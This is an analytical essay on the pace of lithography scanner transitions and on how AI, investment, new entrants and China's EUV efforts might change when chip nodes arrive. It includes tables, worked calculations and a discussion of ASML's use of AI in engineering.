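Their explanation has two parts. A new tool is useful only once suitable masks and resists exist, so they counted trade-journal articles about mask and resist problems for each technology and classed the obstacles as high or low. The old tool may also keep improving, so they measured how much finer its resolution became after the new one went on sale. These results are from a 2011 draft of the study:

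| Transition | Mask and resist obstacles | Room to improve the old tool | Years to outsell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact to proximity printing | Low | Low | 2 |
| Proximity to projection | Low | Low | 2 |
| Projection to G-line (436 nm) | Low | Low | 5 |
| 193 nm dry to immersion | Low | Low | 4 |
| G-line to I-line (365 nm) | Low | High | 7 |
| Projection to electron beam | High | Low | Never |
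| Projection to X-ray | High | Low | Never |
| I-line to 248 nm | High | High | 11 |
| 248 nm to 193 nm dry | High | High | 11 |
| 193 nm dry to 157 nm | High | High | Never |

How quickly a new lithography tool replaces an old one depends both on how much the old tool can still improve and on whether the new tool has the masks and resists it needs. I-line tools could use much the same masks and resists as G-line tools, but took seven years to overtake them because Canon and others kept improving G-line lenses. Projection tools had little room to improve, but electron-beam and X-ray tools failed to displace them because both lacked suitable resists, and X-ray tools also lacked masks.

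Both worked together in the case of the 248 nm tools. Existing resists didn't absorb enough of the new light, so chemists had to invent a type in which each absorbed photon sets off a chain of reactions. Conference papers on the problem began in 1984, four years before the first tool went on sale, and peaked in 1994. Sales rose sharply as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, mask makers had learned to shift the phase of light passing through parts of the mask, which sharpened the image and extended I-line tools from 500 nm to 350 nm.

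Something similar happened with 193 nm tools. In 1991 the industry's roadmap expected 248 nm tools to reach their limit at the 250 nm node in 1996, when 193 nm tools would take over. But the resists for 193 nm were late, so companies moved research money back to 248 nm. The 1999 roadmap put the limit of 248 nm tools at the 130 nm node in 2001, and they reached that node on time. Adner and Kapoor conclude that chipmakers kept up with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors per chip, despite repeated delays to new lithography tools.

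This is good evidence against the view that nodes simply wait for scanners. In both eleven-year transitions, the tool was on sale long before chipmakers adopted it widely, and resists were a large part of the reason. The evidence also supports the supply-chain view more than the view that chipmakers' own learning sets the date. Adner and Kapoor argue that the new tools built on skills chipmakers already had, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why some transitions took so much longer than others.

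However, the study starts counting when a tool goes on sale, so it leaves out the years toolmakers spent getting the machine to work, which made up most of the delay for EUV. It also measures market share, not the dates of nodes. A chipmaker might need a new scanner for just two layers and still buy mostly old ones, so the new scanner could delay the node without ever dominating sales.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Adner and Kapoor measure how much the old tool improved rather than how much it could have improved. The 248 nm tools improved partly because 193 nm tools were late, so their improvement was a result of the slow transition as well as a cause. The study also covers only ten cases from one industry, each classed as high or low on two scales, so a neat fit is weaker evidence than it appears.

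If the pattern holds, High-NA should take over slowly. Low-NA scanners have plenty of room to improve, and High-NA needs new resists but can use masks of the existing size. That puts it between I-line, which took seven years, and 248 nm, which took eleven. Seven years after the first production model would be 2032, which is consistent with TSMC's plan to start in 2030 and add layers later.

### Nodes planned around scanners

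A node that comes out soon after its scanner may not have been waiting for it. Chipmakers plan nodes around promised delivery dates, and toolmakers schedule their machines for the nodes their customers plan, so the two dates would match even if the scanner could have arrived later without delaying the node. Intel's 32 nm node fits the arithmetic for immersion almost perfectly, but Intel was aiming for 2009 anyway because it released a node every two years.

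Scanner delays that occur after the chipmaker has set a node's date are more informative. If the node is also delayed, it was probably waiting for the scanner, but if it still arrives on time, it wasn't.

| Chipmaker's plan | What happened to the scanner | What happened to the node |
|---|---|---|
| 157 nm for Intel's 45 nm node in 2007 | Intel dropped it in 2003 | Came out in 2007 |
| EUV for Intel's 32 nm node in 2009 | Not ready | Came out in 2009 |
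| EUV for Intel's 10 nm node in 2015 | Not ready | Slipped by more than three years |
| High-NA for Intel's 18A node in 2024 | Not ready | Late, but Intel blames other causes |

Chipmakers did not wait for new scanners at the first two nodes. Whether scanners held up the third is disputed, since Intel had also set an unusually ambitious density target, and TSMC reached a similar density without EUV. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if scanners became more important as the alternatives got harder. At 45 nm Intel had to expose a few layers twice, but at 10 nm some features needed up to six rounds of patterning.

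All four cases involve Intel, partly because it announced its lithography plans unusually early. Chipmakers that plan more cautiously, such as TSMC, have fewer surprises. TSMC designs its nodes around scanners it already has, so its schedule could look independent of ASML even if better scanners would have let it plan new nodes sooner.

### Measuring a hidden delay

When a chipmaker launches on time without the new scanner, the cost may show up in density. One can convert lost density into time by asking how long the industry normally takes to make up the difference:

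hidden delay = doubling time × log(density with the scanner / density without it) / log 2

TSMC's two versions of 7 nm, N7 and N7+, are the best pair for this test. N7+ was 15 to 20 percent denser than N7. If density doubles every two years, that gain equals about five to six months of progress, or less if the part that came from smaller circuit blocks is excluded. If density doubles every three years, which is closer to the current rate, the gain equals seven to nine months.

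Scanner limits might have had a larger hidden effect on TSMC's later nodes. On the same logarithmic scale, A14's 20 percent density gain over N2 is only about a third as large as one of the 70 percent gains that led to N7. But transistors and wiring have become harder to shrink for many reasons, and there is no High-NA version of A14 to compare it with.

Density can also miss the damage. A chipmaker might reach its target by adding exposures, and the chips would then be just as dense but more expensive. The measure that would catch this is the cost per working transistor:

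cost per transistor = cost of a finished wafer / (working chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

Suppose doing without a scanner makes a wafer 10 percent more expensive and the chips 10 percent less dense. With the same yield, each transistor costs about 22 percent more. If the extra steps also reduce the share of working chips from 80 to 72 percent, the increase is about 36 percent. A node can therefore arrive on time and be only slightly less dense, yet lose much of the saving chipmakers expect from it.

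Chipmakers rarely publish the wafer costs and yields needed to calculate this. The available figures cover only parts of it. For example, the speed of ASML's dry scanner at 40 nm suggests that double patterning took almost twice as much scanner time as immersion.

Intel's 14A node has High-NA and low-NA versions, so it could provide a better comparison if Intel released their costs and yields. The comparison wouldn't show the full difference in density, because a design that works for both versions can't contain anything the low-NA process can't print.

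## What AI could speed up in developing a scanner

High-NA took ten years to go from published design to delivered machine, even though ASML already had a working light source. AI could shorten the next programme, but how much depends on which steps take the most time. AI models are good at work engineers do on computers, such as coding and simulation, but they can do less to shorten physical steps that take a fixed time, such as polishing a mirror or running a part until it wears out.

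The table divides a scanner programme into seven parts.

| Part | What AI could do | What still takes physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Optical and mechanical design | Compare many more designs using fast, approximate simulations | Building prototypes to confirm the design |
| Control software | Write and check code, predict how parts heat up and drift | Testing on a real scanner |
| Source physics | Choose laser settings and the next experiment | Firing at tin, running parts until they wear out |
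| Mirror making | Plan each correction from the last measurement | Polishing, coating and measuring |
| Integration | Find out why modules don't work together | Assembling and running the whole machine |
| Installation | Keep instructions up to date, find good settings sooner | Shipping, assembly, pumping out the air |
| Customer qualification | Choose the most useful tests, spot defects earlier | Processing the wafers |

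### ASML's deal with Mistral

Much of the public evidence on AI in scanner engineering comes from ASML. In September 2025 it led a funding round for Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. ASML invested €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of Mistral, and the two companies agreed to explore the use of AI in ASML's products, research and operations (ASML, 2025). ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development that year.

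Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists the first uses: AI agents look for reliability problems in software, search machine logs for the causes of faults, and write technical documentation. Language models already do these jobs in other industries.

In *Financial performance*, part of ASML's 2025 annual report, chief financial officer Roger Dassen says that AI is helping engineers bring products out sooner. He also says that ASML measures efficiency as output per person. Higher output per person could mean that teams finish earlier, or only that ASML needs fewer people. ASML also has an interest in sounding positive about AI, since it owns part of Mistral and sells the machines that make AI chips.

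### Designing parts and writing code

Engineers simulate a part before they build it, and a detailed simulation can take a day. A surrogate model is a faster substitute. Engineers run the full simulation many times, train a neural network on the results, and use it to estimate the result for a new design. ASML thinks a surrogate model could cut the time for a fluid-flow simulation of one component in the EUV source from 24 hours to seconds.

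Faster simulation saves little time directly. If a component takes a day to simulate and two months to make and test, removing the day shortens the cycle by less than 2 percent. The larger gain is that engineers can compare thousands of shapes before they make one, so they may need fewer prototypes. ASML (2026) reported in June that it had explored more than 12,000 designs with the help of AI, but didn't say how many prototypes or months this had saved.

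AI is probably further along in software. ASML has given coding tools to thousands of its developers and reports significant productivity gains, but gives no figure. It is also adopting versions of Mistral's tools trained on ASML's own source code. According to AI Futures Project, EUV machines rely on millions of lines of code, so faster programming could matter a good deal. But a scanner's software controls stages and lasers, so engineers eventually have to test it on a machine, which may be busy or not yet built.

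AI can also become part of the scanner's control software. An ASML scanner has more than 100,000 sensors and actuators (parts that move or adjust things). The mask absorbs some of the light, warms up and expands, which shifts the printed pattern. ASML says AI could, for example, predict the right correction for this shift faster and more accurately.

Dassen says a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree may matter. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, so a 300 mm wafer that warms by a thousandth of a degree grows by about 0.8 nm. That is slightly more than the 0.7 nm overlay specification for High-NA, and it would add to the overlay error unless the scanner corrected for it.

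### Tuning the light source

The clearest example of AI improving a production scanner is in the light source. ASML uses AI to choose and calibrate the source's settings, which used to take more trial and error. In early tests on EUV scanners at a customer, this increased the power that reached the wafer. ASML didn't publish the size of the gain or the number of machines tested.

Tuning the light source by trial and error is slow. ASML's 1,000-watt source hits each tin droplet with three laser pulses. If engineers can adjust the energy, length and timing of each pulse, they have nine settings, and trying five values of each in every combination would take almost two million tests.

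Bayesian optimisation is a common way to search so many options. It starts with a few trials at random settings. A statistical model then predicts the result for every untried setting, along with how uncertain each prediction is. The next trial uses a setting where the predicted result is good or the uncertainty is large, and the model is updated with the result. *Bayesian optimization of longitudinally aligned CNT targets* (2026) applies the method to a laser that fires at carbon nanotubes to accelerate electrons. The researchers adjusted four features of the target, starting from ten random simulations. They chose the method because a full scan would have needed far more of these computationally demanding simulations.

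That work was in simulation only, and its plasma is very different from a scanner's. *Emittance Minimization for Aberration Correction II* (2024) applied a similar method to a real machine, an electron microscope. A neural network estimated the quality of the lens settings from ten images, and Bayesian optimisation used these scores to start adjusting the lenses. Aligning a scanner's mirrors is a comparable problem, though the parts are much heavier and the tolerances far tighter.

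Surrogate models work for plasma too, but the simulations used to train them must be run first. *Building robust surrogate models of laser-plasma interactions using large scale PIC simulation* (Smith, Lancaster and colleagues, 2024) used 800 simulations of a laser hitting a solid target, which took 84,000 processor-hours, or 105 each. Training the surrogate then took about a minute, and it makes a prediction in a fraction of a second. The simulations were one-dimensional and modelled radiation other than EUV.

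A surrogate also reproduces the errors of the simulations it learns from. Theory still often mispredicts the shape of the tin sheets in an EUV source, and a surrogate built on it would be faster but make the same mistake. Engineers would still have to fire a laser at real tin to learn the actual shape.

Optimisers are also limited to the settings that engineers give them. The biggest improvements at Cymer came from design changes, such as adding a pre-pulse, which nobody could have found by tuning a source that had only one pulse. More capable AI might suggest such changes, but ASML's results so far don't show AI doing this.

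### Mirrors, assembly and installation

ASML's published examples of AI don't cover mirror making, which Zeiss does. In principle, AI could help by predicting more accurately how much material each polishing step will remove. This could reduce the number of rounds of polishing and measuring, but not the time each round takes. For example, if a mirror needed seven two-week rounds instead of ten, it would be ready in 14 weeks instead of 20.

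About 80 percent of ASML's bill of materials comes from outside suppliers, and a scanner can't ship until the last essential part arrives. If AI speeds up ASML's work but not its slowest supplier's, the scanner may not ship any sooner.

Assembly and installation involve a lot of planning and paperwork that AI can speed up. An AI system at ASML now updates more than 90,000 work instructions that about 15,000 engineers use, and Dassen says AI helps find the best order for the production steps. ASML also expects better source settings to make starting up a machine quicker. But assembling a High-NA scanner takes six months, and most of that is physical work.

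### Finding faults

When a complex machine stops, one fault can set off many others. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in ALS EPICS Event Logs* (Sulc and Hellert, 2025) describes this problem at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays for research. A single fault there can generate thousands of log entries within seconds, making the original cause hard to find. The paper's system treats the log as a kind of language, learns which sequences of events are normal, and flags those that aren't.

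ASML has tried something similar on its own products. In early pilots with Mistral, AI found the cause of certain faults more than 70 percent faster than engineers did, with the same accuracy.

The benefit of AI diagnosis for High-NA scanners depends on how much of their downtime goes to diagnosis. The rest goes to things like waiting for parts, replacing them and planned maintenance. High-NA scanners were down 16 percent of the time in July 2026. If diagnosis took a third of that downtime and AI cut diagnosis time by 70 percent for every fault, availability would rise to about 88 percent. With the same cut, it would reach ASML's target of 90 percent only if diagnosis took more than half of the downtime.

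AI diagnosis is also likely to help least when a scanner is new, because there are few past faults to learn from. ASML says that newer and more complex systems such as EUV still rely heavily on human expertise. Van Gerven says the company's engineers are now applying what they learned on low-NA scanners to High-NA. The ten High-NA machines at customers are producing data that should help, but the next type of scanner will again have new parts with no record of failures.

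There is little independent evidence on how well AI diagnoses faults. *SemiFA* (2026) presents AI agents that write reports on defective chips. In one example, the system links a long scratch to a pressure problem logged 45 minutes earlier in the device that holds the wafer. The researchers made up the equipment records, so the example shows that the system can write a plausible explanation, but not that it would find the true cause in a fab. *LDU-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand lithography defects, leaves out process logs and equipment records because they are often too sensitive to publish.

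### Waiting for wafers

The chipmaker's qualification work may be the hardest part to speed up. If each batch of wafers took six months and a chipmaker had to finish one before starting the next, it could complete only six rounds of trial and correction in three years. In practice, chipmakers overlap batches and test short sequences of steps, but some problems show up only in a finished chip.

AI can help a chipmaker learn more from each round. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LithoWorld*, trained a system on microscope images of wafers printed at many combinations of focus and exposure. When a pattern comes out wrong, the system uses the image to suggest how to change the settings. In 200 tests, its suggestions led to an acceptable pattern 88.5 percent of the time, though only 46 percent were safely inside the acceptable range. The best competing method scored only 2.5 percentage points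 lower on the first measure. The tests used recorded images of real wafers and were not run in a working fab.

Faster inspection shortens the wait more directly. ASML's eScan1100 scans for defects with 25 electron beams at once and can reveal yield problems up to a month and a half earlier than the electrical tests at the end of production, which would be a quarter of a six-month round. Most of the gain comes from the extra beams, although ASML also uses machine learning in its electron-beam systems to detect defects and choose where to inspect.

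### How many trials could AI replace?

AI Futures Project is hopeful about what more powerful AI could do for lithography. Better simulation could reduce the number of physical experiments, automated laboratories could run the remaining ones faster, and automated researchers could learn more from each. These gains would multiply, so if simulation halved the number of experiments and the laboratory ran the rest twice as fast, the work would take a quarter of the time.

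An automated laboratory can also run all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as one person works. That helps when experiments wait for staff, but not when they wait for a machine that already runs day and night.

Even so, AI Futures Project expects physical experiments to remain the bottleneck for much of the work, and calls the size of the speed-up a large source of uncertainty. Durability tests show why. Bad designs often fail quickly. In 2011, only 11 hours of firing showed that Cymer's collector mirror wouldn't last, but confirming that a better mirror survives 100 billion pulses takes at least 23 days at the same rate. AI could spot early signs of wear and stop a hopeless test sooner, but a forecast based on the first few days could miss damage that begins later, such as a slow build-up of tin.

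New scanners also depend on materials from other companies. Tom's Hardware points out that the 1,000-watt source will need new resists and pellicles. In September 2026, when ASML was already using AI in much of its engineering, it and TSMC still allowed until 2033 to bring larger masks into production (ASML, 2026). That schedule may be cautious, but the companies evidently aren't counting on AI to remove most of the wait.

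AI's progress is easiest to measure in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the best models of March 2025 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The length of task that the best models could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months.

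This kind of progress should carry over well to a scanner's software and simulations, but poorly to its hardware. A company with enough computers can run hundreds of software tests at once, but Zeiss can't copy a half-polished mirror to try several ways of finishing it. Even in software, a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't halve the length of a project, because people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

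### What happens to a ten-year programme

A simple calculation shows how much the slow parts matter. If the stages follow one another, the total time is

total = design time / design speed-up + hardware time / hardware speed-up + qualification time / qualification speed-up

This example uses invented numbers. A scanner programme takes ten years, with three for design and software, four for hardware and three for qualification. If AI made design and software five times as fast, hardware 1.25 times as fast and qualification 1.5 times as fast, the stages would take 0.6, 3.2 and 2 years, or 5.8 in total. Even if design and software took no time, the programme would still take 5.2 years.

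The result depends on how the ten years were divided. The next table keeps the same three speed-ups and varies the shares.

| Design and software | Hardware | Qualification | Total with AI | Total with instant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 3 years | 4 years | 3 years | 5.8 years | 5.2 years |
| 2 years | 5 years | 3 years | 6.4 years | 6.0 years |
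| 1 year | 5 years | 4 years | 6.9 years | 6.7 years |

Once design is five times as fast, speeding it up further saves little time. In the original example, making design instant would save another 0.6 years. Raising the hardware speed-up from 1.25 to about 1.54 would save the same amount. A company that wanted its next scanner sooner might therefore do better to work on slightly faster polishing and testing than on much better design software.

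The speed-ups are even less certain than the shares. If AI didn't speed up hardware or qualification at all, the total would be 7.6 years. Under the optimistic assumption that design and software become ten times as fast and the other two stages twice as fast, it would be 3.8 years. If AI doubled the speed of design and software and changed nothing else, it would be 8.5 years.

Real stages also overlap. If programmers write the control software while Zeiss polishes the mirrors, finishing the code sooner saves no time. The formula then overstates the benefit of faster software.

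ASML and Zeiss expect a Hyper-NA scanner to be ready in about ten years. If AI cut that to 5.8 years, as in the example, the scanner would be ready around 2032. But Malik reports that ASML's Jos Benschop expects chipmakers to need it only in the second half of the 2030s. Unless AI also sped up the rest of chipmaking, the scanner would arrive several years early, and no node would come out sooner because of it.

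### If AI speeds up the chipmaker more

AI may well help chipmakers more than it helps ASML. A fab produces large amounts of data every day, and a chipmaker can often test a better recipe on its next wafers without waiting for a new machine.

In that case, scanners would hold up nodes more often. In the earlier invented example, the scanner would allow production in January 2033, but the transistor wouldn't be ready until January 2034. Suppose AI helps the chipmaker finish the transistor and everything else 18 months sooner, in July 2032. Production would start only 12 months sooner, in January 2033, because the scanner wouldn't be ready before then.

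AI could also shorten the time the chipmaker needs to build a process around the scanner. If that time fell from three years to two, the node could still come out in July 2032, because the scanner would no longer hold it up. Faster qualification can therefore make up for some of a scanner's lateness, whereas faster work on transistors makes that lateness matter more.

### If AI makes the old scanner last longer

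AI could also reduce the need for a new scanner by getting more out of the existing one. ASML has used AI for more than a decade to speed up optical proximity correction of masks. In January 2026, it worked with a customer to complete an early validation of its first generative AI tool for this correction.

EUV masks are hard to simulate because their patterns are thick enough to affect how light reflects. Exact calculations take a lot of computing power. According to *Physics-Informed Neural Systems for the Simulation of EUV Electromagnetic Wave Diffraction* (2026), earlier neural networks needed large sets of solved examples and often weren't accurate enough. The paper's networks learn from the equations for light, so they don't need solved examples. Its results come from simulations, not printed wafers.

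Better correction could lower k1, the process factor in the resolution formula. Reducing it from 0.32 to 0.27, which immersion scanners have reached, could let low-NA EUV scanners print 11 nm lines instead of 13 nm, so some layers would need only one low-NA exposure. But the finest wires at N2 have a half-pitch of about 10.5 nm, so they would still need several exposures or a High-NA scanner. Computing cannot get a single low-NA exposure below 10.2 nm. Random variation in the number of photons is also an obstacle, and better masks can only partly reduce it.

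AI could make those extra exposures cheaper too. Kurt Ronse of imec says in SemiWiki that the critical problem in double patterning is placing the edges of the two patterns accurately, and that TSMC can rely on its experience with this instead of High-NA for now. If AI improves the alignment, the second exposure will ruin fewer chips. High-NA is cheaper than two low-NA exposures only if the extra work and losses from double patterning cost more than about half an exposure. Better alignment could therefore keep chipmakers on the old scanner for longer, though it would matter less for layers that need three exposures, where High-NA is already cheaper.

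AI also benefits High-NA. In 2025 ASML improved its software for adjusting the illumination, mask and optics of High-NA scanners together, partly with machine learning. But the older low-NA EUV scanners have an advantage because there are far more of them to learn from. ASML booked sales of 44 low-NA EUV scanners in 2025 and only four High-NA ones. AI could therefore delay the switch to High-NA, much as better lenses and masks delayed earlier transitions.

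## Whether more money and new entrants could shorten the wait

AI also raises demand for scanners, because chipmakers order more of them to meet AI companies' demand for chips. ASML could spend the extra revenue on its next scanner. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company expects €44 billion to €45 billion for the whole year.

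Money and new companies could help the industry get either more of today's scanners or a new kind that prints finer features. A shortage of today's scanners mainly limits how many chips the industry makes, while the lack of a new kind can limit how fine the chips' features are.

### The queue for today's scanners

ASML (2026) announced in July that it would ship about 65 low-NA EUV scanners and about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. It planned to raise both figures by 30 percent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028.

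| Year | Low-NA EUV scanners | Immersion scanners | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | About 130 | Sold |
| 2026 | About 65 | About 130 | Expected |
| 2027 | About 85 | About 170 | Planned |
| 2028 | About 110 | About 220 | Under study |

ASML already had nearly all the low-NA orders it needed for 2027, so a chipmaker that placed a new order in summer 2026 probably faced a wait until 2028. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) quotes chief financial officer Roger Dassen calling 85 scanners a good balance between what customers wanted and what suppliers could manage.

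The balance lasted three months, until ASML said in October that its planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. The company also said it was looking for ways to add more than the second 30 percent. Some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and even 2030, but these inquiries aren't sales, and customers can still change their forecasts before the machines arrive (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

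Output is growing faster than the number of machines. Dassen said that 30 percent more EUV scanners in 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity, because the newer models ASML will be shipping make the average machine about 12 percent faster. Chipmakers are also buying upgrades for scanners they already own. Many of these upgrades are mostly software, so they take little machine time to install.

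ASML has the money to expand, since it made a profit of €5.0 billion in the third quarter. It also has enough space for now. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, told analysts that ASML could achieve both 30 percent capacity increases within its existing clean rooms. For later growth, it began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

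ASML's suppliers, above all Zeiss, are probably the tighter limit, as ASML has acknowledged. Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026) reports that Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip division, was confident that Zeiss could meet the demand. But he said so in August, before ASML admitted its own plans were too small.

Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026) puts the expansion of Zeiss's main site at about 25,000 square metres of production space. The building that opened in July, four years after groundbreaking, is for offices. If another expansion took as long, one approved in late 2026 would produce no extra mirrors before late 2030. More money therefore shortens the wait slowly, except where a supplier can increase output from its existing buildings.

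### Does a shortage delay a node?

A chipmaker needs few scanners to start a new node. A low-NA scanner that exposes 220 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 143,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each wafer takes 20 EUV exposures (an invented figure), that is enough for about 7,100 finished wafers. A first production line of 20,000 wafers a month would then need three scanners, or six if real production ran at half that speed, and ASML is shipping about 65 this year.

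A shortage of scanners doesn't seem to be delaying new nodes. In an interview in ASML (2026), Fouquet said that customers were adding a lot of capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nm to meet demand from AI, expanding 2 nm as aggressively as possible, and starting to look at 1.4 nm. A chipmaker that urgently wanted to launch a new node could use its next few scanners for that node instead of for a 5 nm line.

A chipmaker might not want to use its scanners to develop a new node. An older node with good yield earns money straight away, while a new one may produce defective wafers for a year or more. If customers will buy every 3 nm chip a fab can make, the fab gives up more revenue by using a scanner for development. A smaller chipmaker at the back of the queue for scanners could have to wait even if it has everything else it needs for a new node. A new node may also be of little use to a phone maker that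 needs tens of millions of chips if the first production line can't supply them.

The shortage could also change which scanner chipmakers choose. Dassen said that strong demand gave ASML more freedom on prices. If the low-NA scanner became 10 percent more expensive and nothing else changed, a High-NA exposure would cost about 2.3 times as much as a low-NA one, instead of 2.5. One High-NA exposure would then be cheaper than two low-NA exposures if the extra work between the two cost more than about 0.3 of a low-NA exposure, instead of 0.5. A shortage of low-NA scanners might therefore lead chipmakers to adopt High-NA sooner, provided ASML can build the machines. Fouquet said that ASML wasn't sacrificing High-NA supply to make more low-NA machines, though it sold only one High-NA system in the second quarter.

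### What ASML does with the money

So far the boom has hardly changed ASML's research budget. The company spent a little under €1.2 billion a quarter on research and development in 2025 and expected to spend about €1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it also spent €1.1 billion buying back shares.

This suggests ASML doesn't think a larger budget would bring a profitable new scanner much sooner. It may be short of experienced people rather than money, or it may see no reason to hurry, since it expects chipmakers to need Hyper-NA only in the second half of the 2030s. Extra money did help when ASML bought Cymer in 2013, but EUV research had been underfunded for years. ASML now has cash left over for its shareholders, so it has probably already paid for the most useful experiments.

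An outsider might still do better by trying something that ASML isn't. Three such attempts use particle accelerators or X-rays.

### xLight's free-electron laser

xLight, an American company, wants to replace the tin source and keep the rest of the scanner. AI Futures Project describes its plan to make EUV light with a large accelerator and free-electron lasers, then pipe the light to ASML scanners in the fab.

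In a free-electron laser, an accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets whose poles alternate. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side, and the swinging electrons give off light. That light pushes them into thin slices one wavelength apart, so their waves add up to a strong beam. The wavelength is

wavelength = magnet period × (1 + K²/2) / (2 × γ²)

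Here γ is an electron's energy divided by its energy at rest, and K measures how strongly the magnets bend its path. With a magnet period of 3 cm and K equal to 1, producing 13.5 nm light requires a γ of about 1,290, which is an electron energy of about 660 million electronvolts. An accelerator for that energy is typically tens of metres long, so it needs its own room or building. But it uses no tin that could splash onto a collector mirror.

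A free-electron laser at 13.5 nm wouldn't print finer lines, because the wavelength and the optics would stay the same. It would make scanners faster. Assuming, as before, that a High-NA scanner spends 60 percent of its time exposing wafers, a brighter source would raise its output like this:

| Source power | Wafers an hour |
|---|---|
| Today's | 175 |
| Twice as much | 250 |
| Four times as much | 318 |
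| Unlimited | 437 |

The last row is the limit that the stages set, since the scanner still has to move the wafer. Chipmakers could also use the extra light for a higher dose, which reduces the random variation in where photons land. Either way, xLight would help more with the shortage of scanners and the cost of High-NA than with resolution.

xLight is also competing with a source that keeps getting better, since ASML plans to have its 1,000-watt version in production around 2030. To displace it, xLight has to show more than bright light. It must carry the beam to each scanner without losing too much at the mirrors along the way, match it to optics that Zeiss designed for a different source, and keep the dose steady. If one accelerator feeds a whole row of scanners, a breakdown stops all of them, so a fab would probably want a spare. ASML would probably have to cooperate too, because it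 makes and services the scanners.

The best argument for xLight's approach is the history of immersion lithography, which reached production quickly partly because chipmakers could keep their masks and resists. xLight's approach requires even less change to wafer processing, but far more change to the fab building.

### Substrate's X-rays

Substrate, another American company, is trying to build complete X-ray lithography systems to compete with ASML's. AI Futures Project calls this more speculative than xLight's plan.

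X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, so diffraction blurs the pattern less. But earlier X-ray tools failed for lack of suitable masks and resists, while optical tools kept improving.

The short wavelength of X-rays creates another difficulty. At 1 nm, for example, each photon carries 13.5 times as much energy as an EUV photon, so the same dose contains 13.5 times fewer photons. The number landing on each spot would therefore vary randomly by about 3.7 times as much, relative to the average. Substrate could raise the dose, but that would require a stronger source or more time for each wafer.

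Substrate also needs more than a new light source, since it has no ASML scanner to put one in. It has to develop the masks, find the resists and build stages that align layers to within a nanometre or so. If it succeeded, it could offer chipmakers finer features and a second supplier. But a company that starts with a new kind of light has to solve most of the problems that made EUV take 22 years, and few of the people who solved them work outside ASML and its partners.

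### An accelerator at Tsinghua

China's most developed alternative light source comes from researchers associated with Tsinghua University in Beijing. They use steady-state microbunching (SSMB), in which electrons circulate in a ring while a laser helps squeeze them into bunches much shorter than the wavelength of the light they are meant to produce.

Short bunches matter because their electrons emit in step. A thousand electrons at random positions produce a thousand times the power of one electron. When they emit in step, their waves add up and the power is a million times that of one. The ring also reuses its electrons on each lap, whereas many free-electron lasers use each bunch only once.

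The researchers have reportedly received funding to build a test site in Xiongan, a new city south of Beijing. AI Futures Project considers such efforts early and advises heavy scepticism, because producing EUV light is far from building a commercial machine. China has further to go than xLight, because an American fab already has EUV scanners that could use a new source and China has none. Even with a perfect ring, China would still need mirrors, stages, masks and resists, and years of work to make them function together.

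### China's prototype

China's main EUV effort copies ASML's approach. It is the best available test of whether a follower can go faster than the pioneer, because its engineers know which design works and the Chinese government badly wants the machine.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project with extensive involvement from Huawei had built a prototype. It combines parts from old ASML machines with parts from Nikon, Canon and ASML's suppliers. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to copy them, and earned bonuses for reassembling them. Former ASML employees also worked on the project, and people in it said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them.

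Köhler (2026), in *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?*, cites Reuters' description of a machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It could make EUV light but hadn't produced a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, though several people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Köhler still relied on that account in September 2026, so there is little public evidence of progress since.

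China's record with older scanners is mixed. SMEE, its long-standing lithography company, started in 2002 to make DUV machines. It sold a 248 nm tool for a while from 2011, then dropped it for lack of interest. SMEE has been slower than ASML was, even though it knew what to build. ASML took 15 years to get from its first 248 nm tool in 1991 to a production immersion scanner in 2006. SMEE has now had 15 years since its own 248 nm tool, and there is no evidence that it has sold an immersion scanner.

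Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to Huawei, has moved faster. It apparently started in 2022, and by September 2025 SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion scanner, with mass production planned for as early as 2027. Little is known about the scale of the tests or which layers they covered.

### A forecast from ASML's own history

AI Futures Project (2026) forecasts when China will use its own EUV machines for large-scale commercial production at 5 nm or better. It measures how long ASML or the industry took to get from one milestone to another and adds that time to a comparable starting point in China.

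One comparison is between products. By one estimate, China's 2025 prototype is about as advanced as the demo tools that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. The other comparison is between whole industries. The American EUV consortium formed in 1997, 23 years before TSMC's 5 nm node. China's serious effort began either in 2015, when an industrial plan made EUV a goal, or around 2021, when Huawei turned to chipmaking equipment.

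They apply the same two methods to immersion scanners good enough for 7 nm.

| Machine | Method | Time the pioneers took | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Product | 12–14 years | 2025 prototype | 2037–2039 |
| EUV | Industry | 23 years | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| Immersion | Product | 8–11 years | 2025 prototype | 2033–2036 |
| Immersion | Industry | 30 or 27 years | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |

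The authors treat these dates as a baseline to adjust, and they list reasons to move them in both directions.

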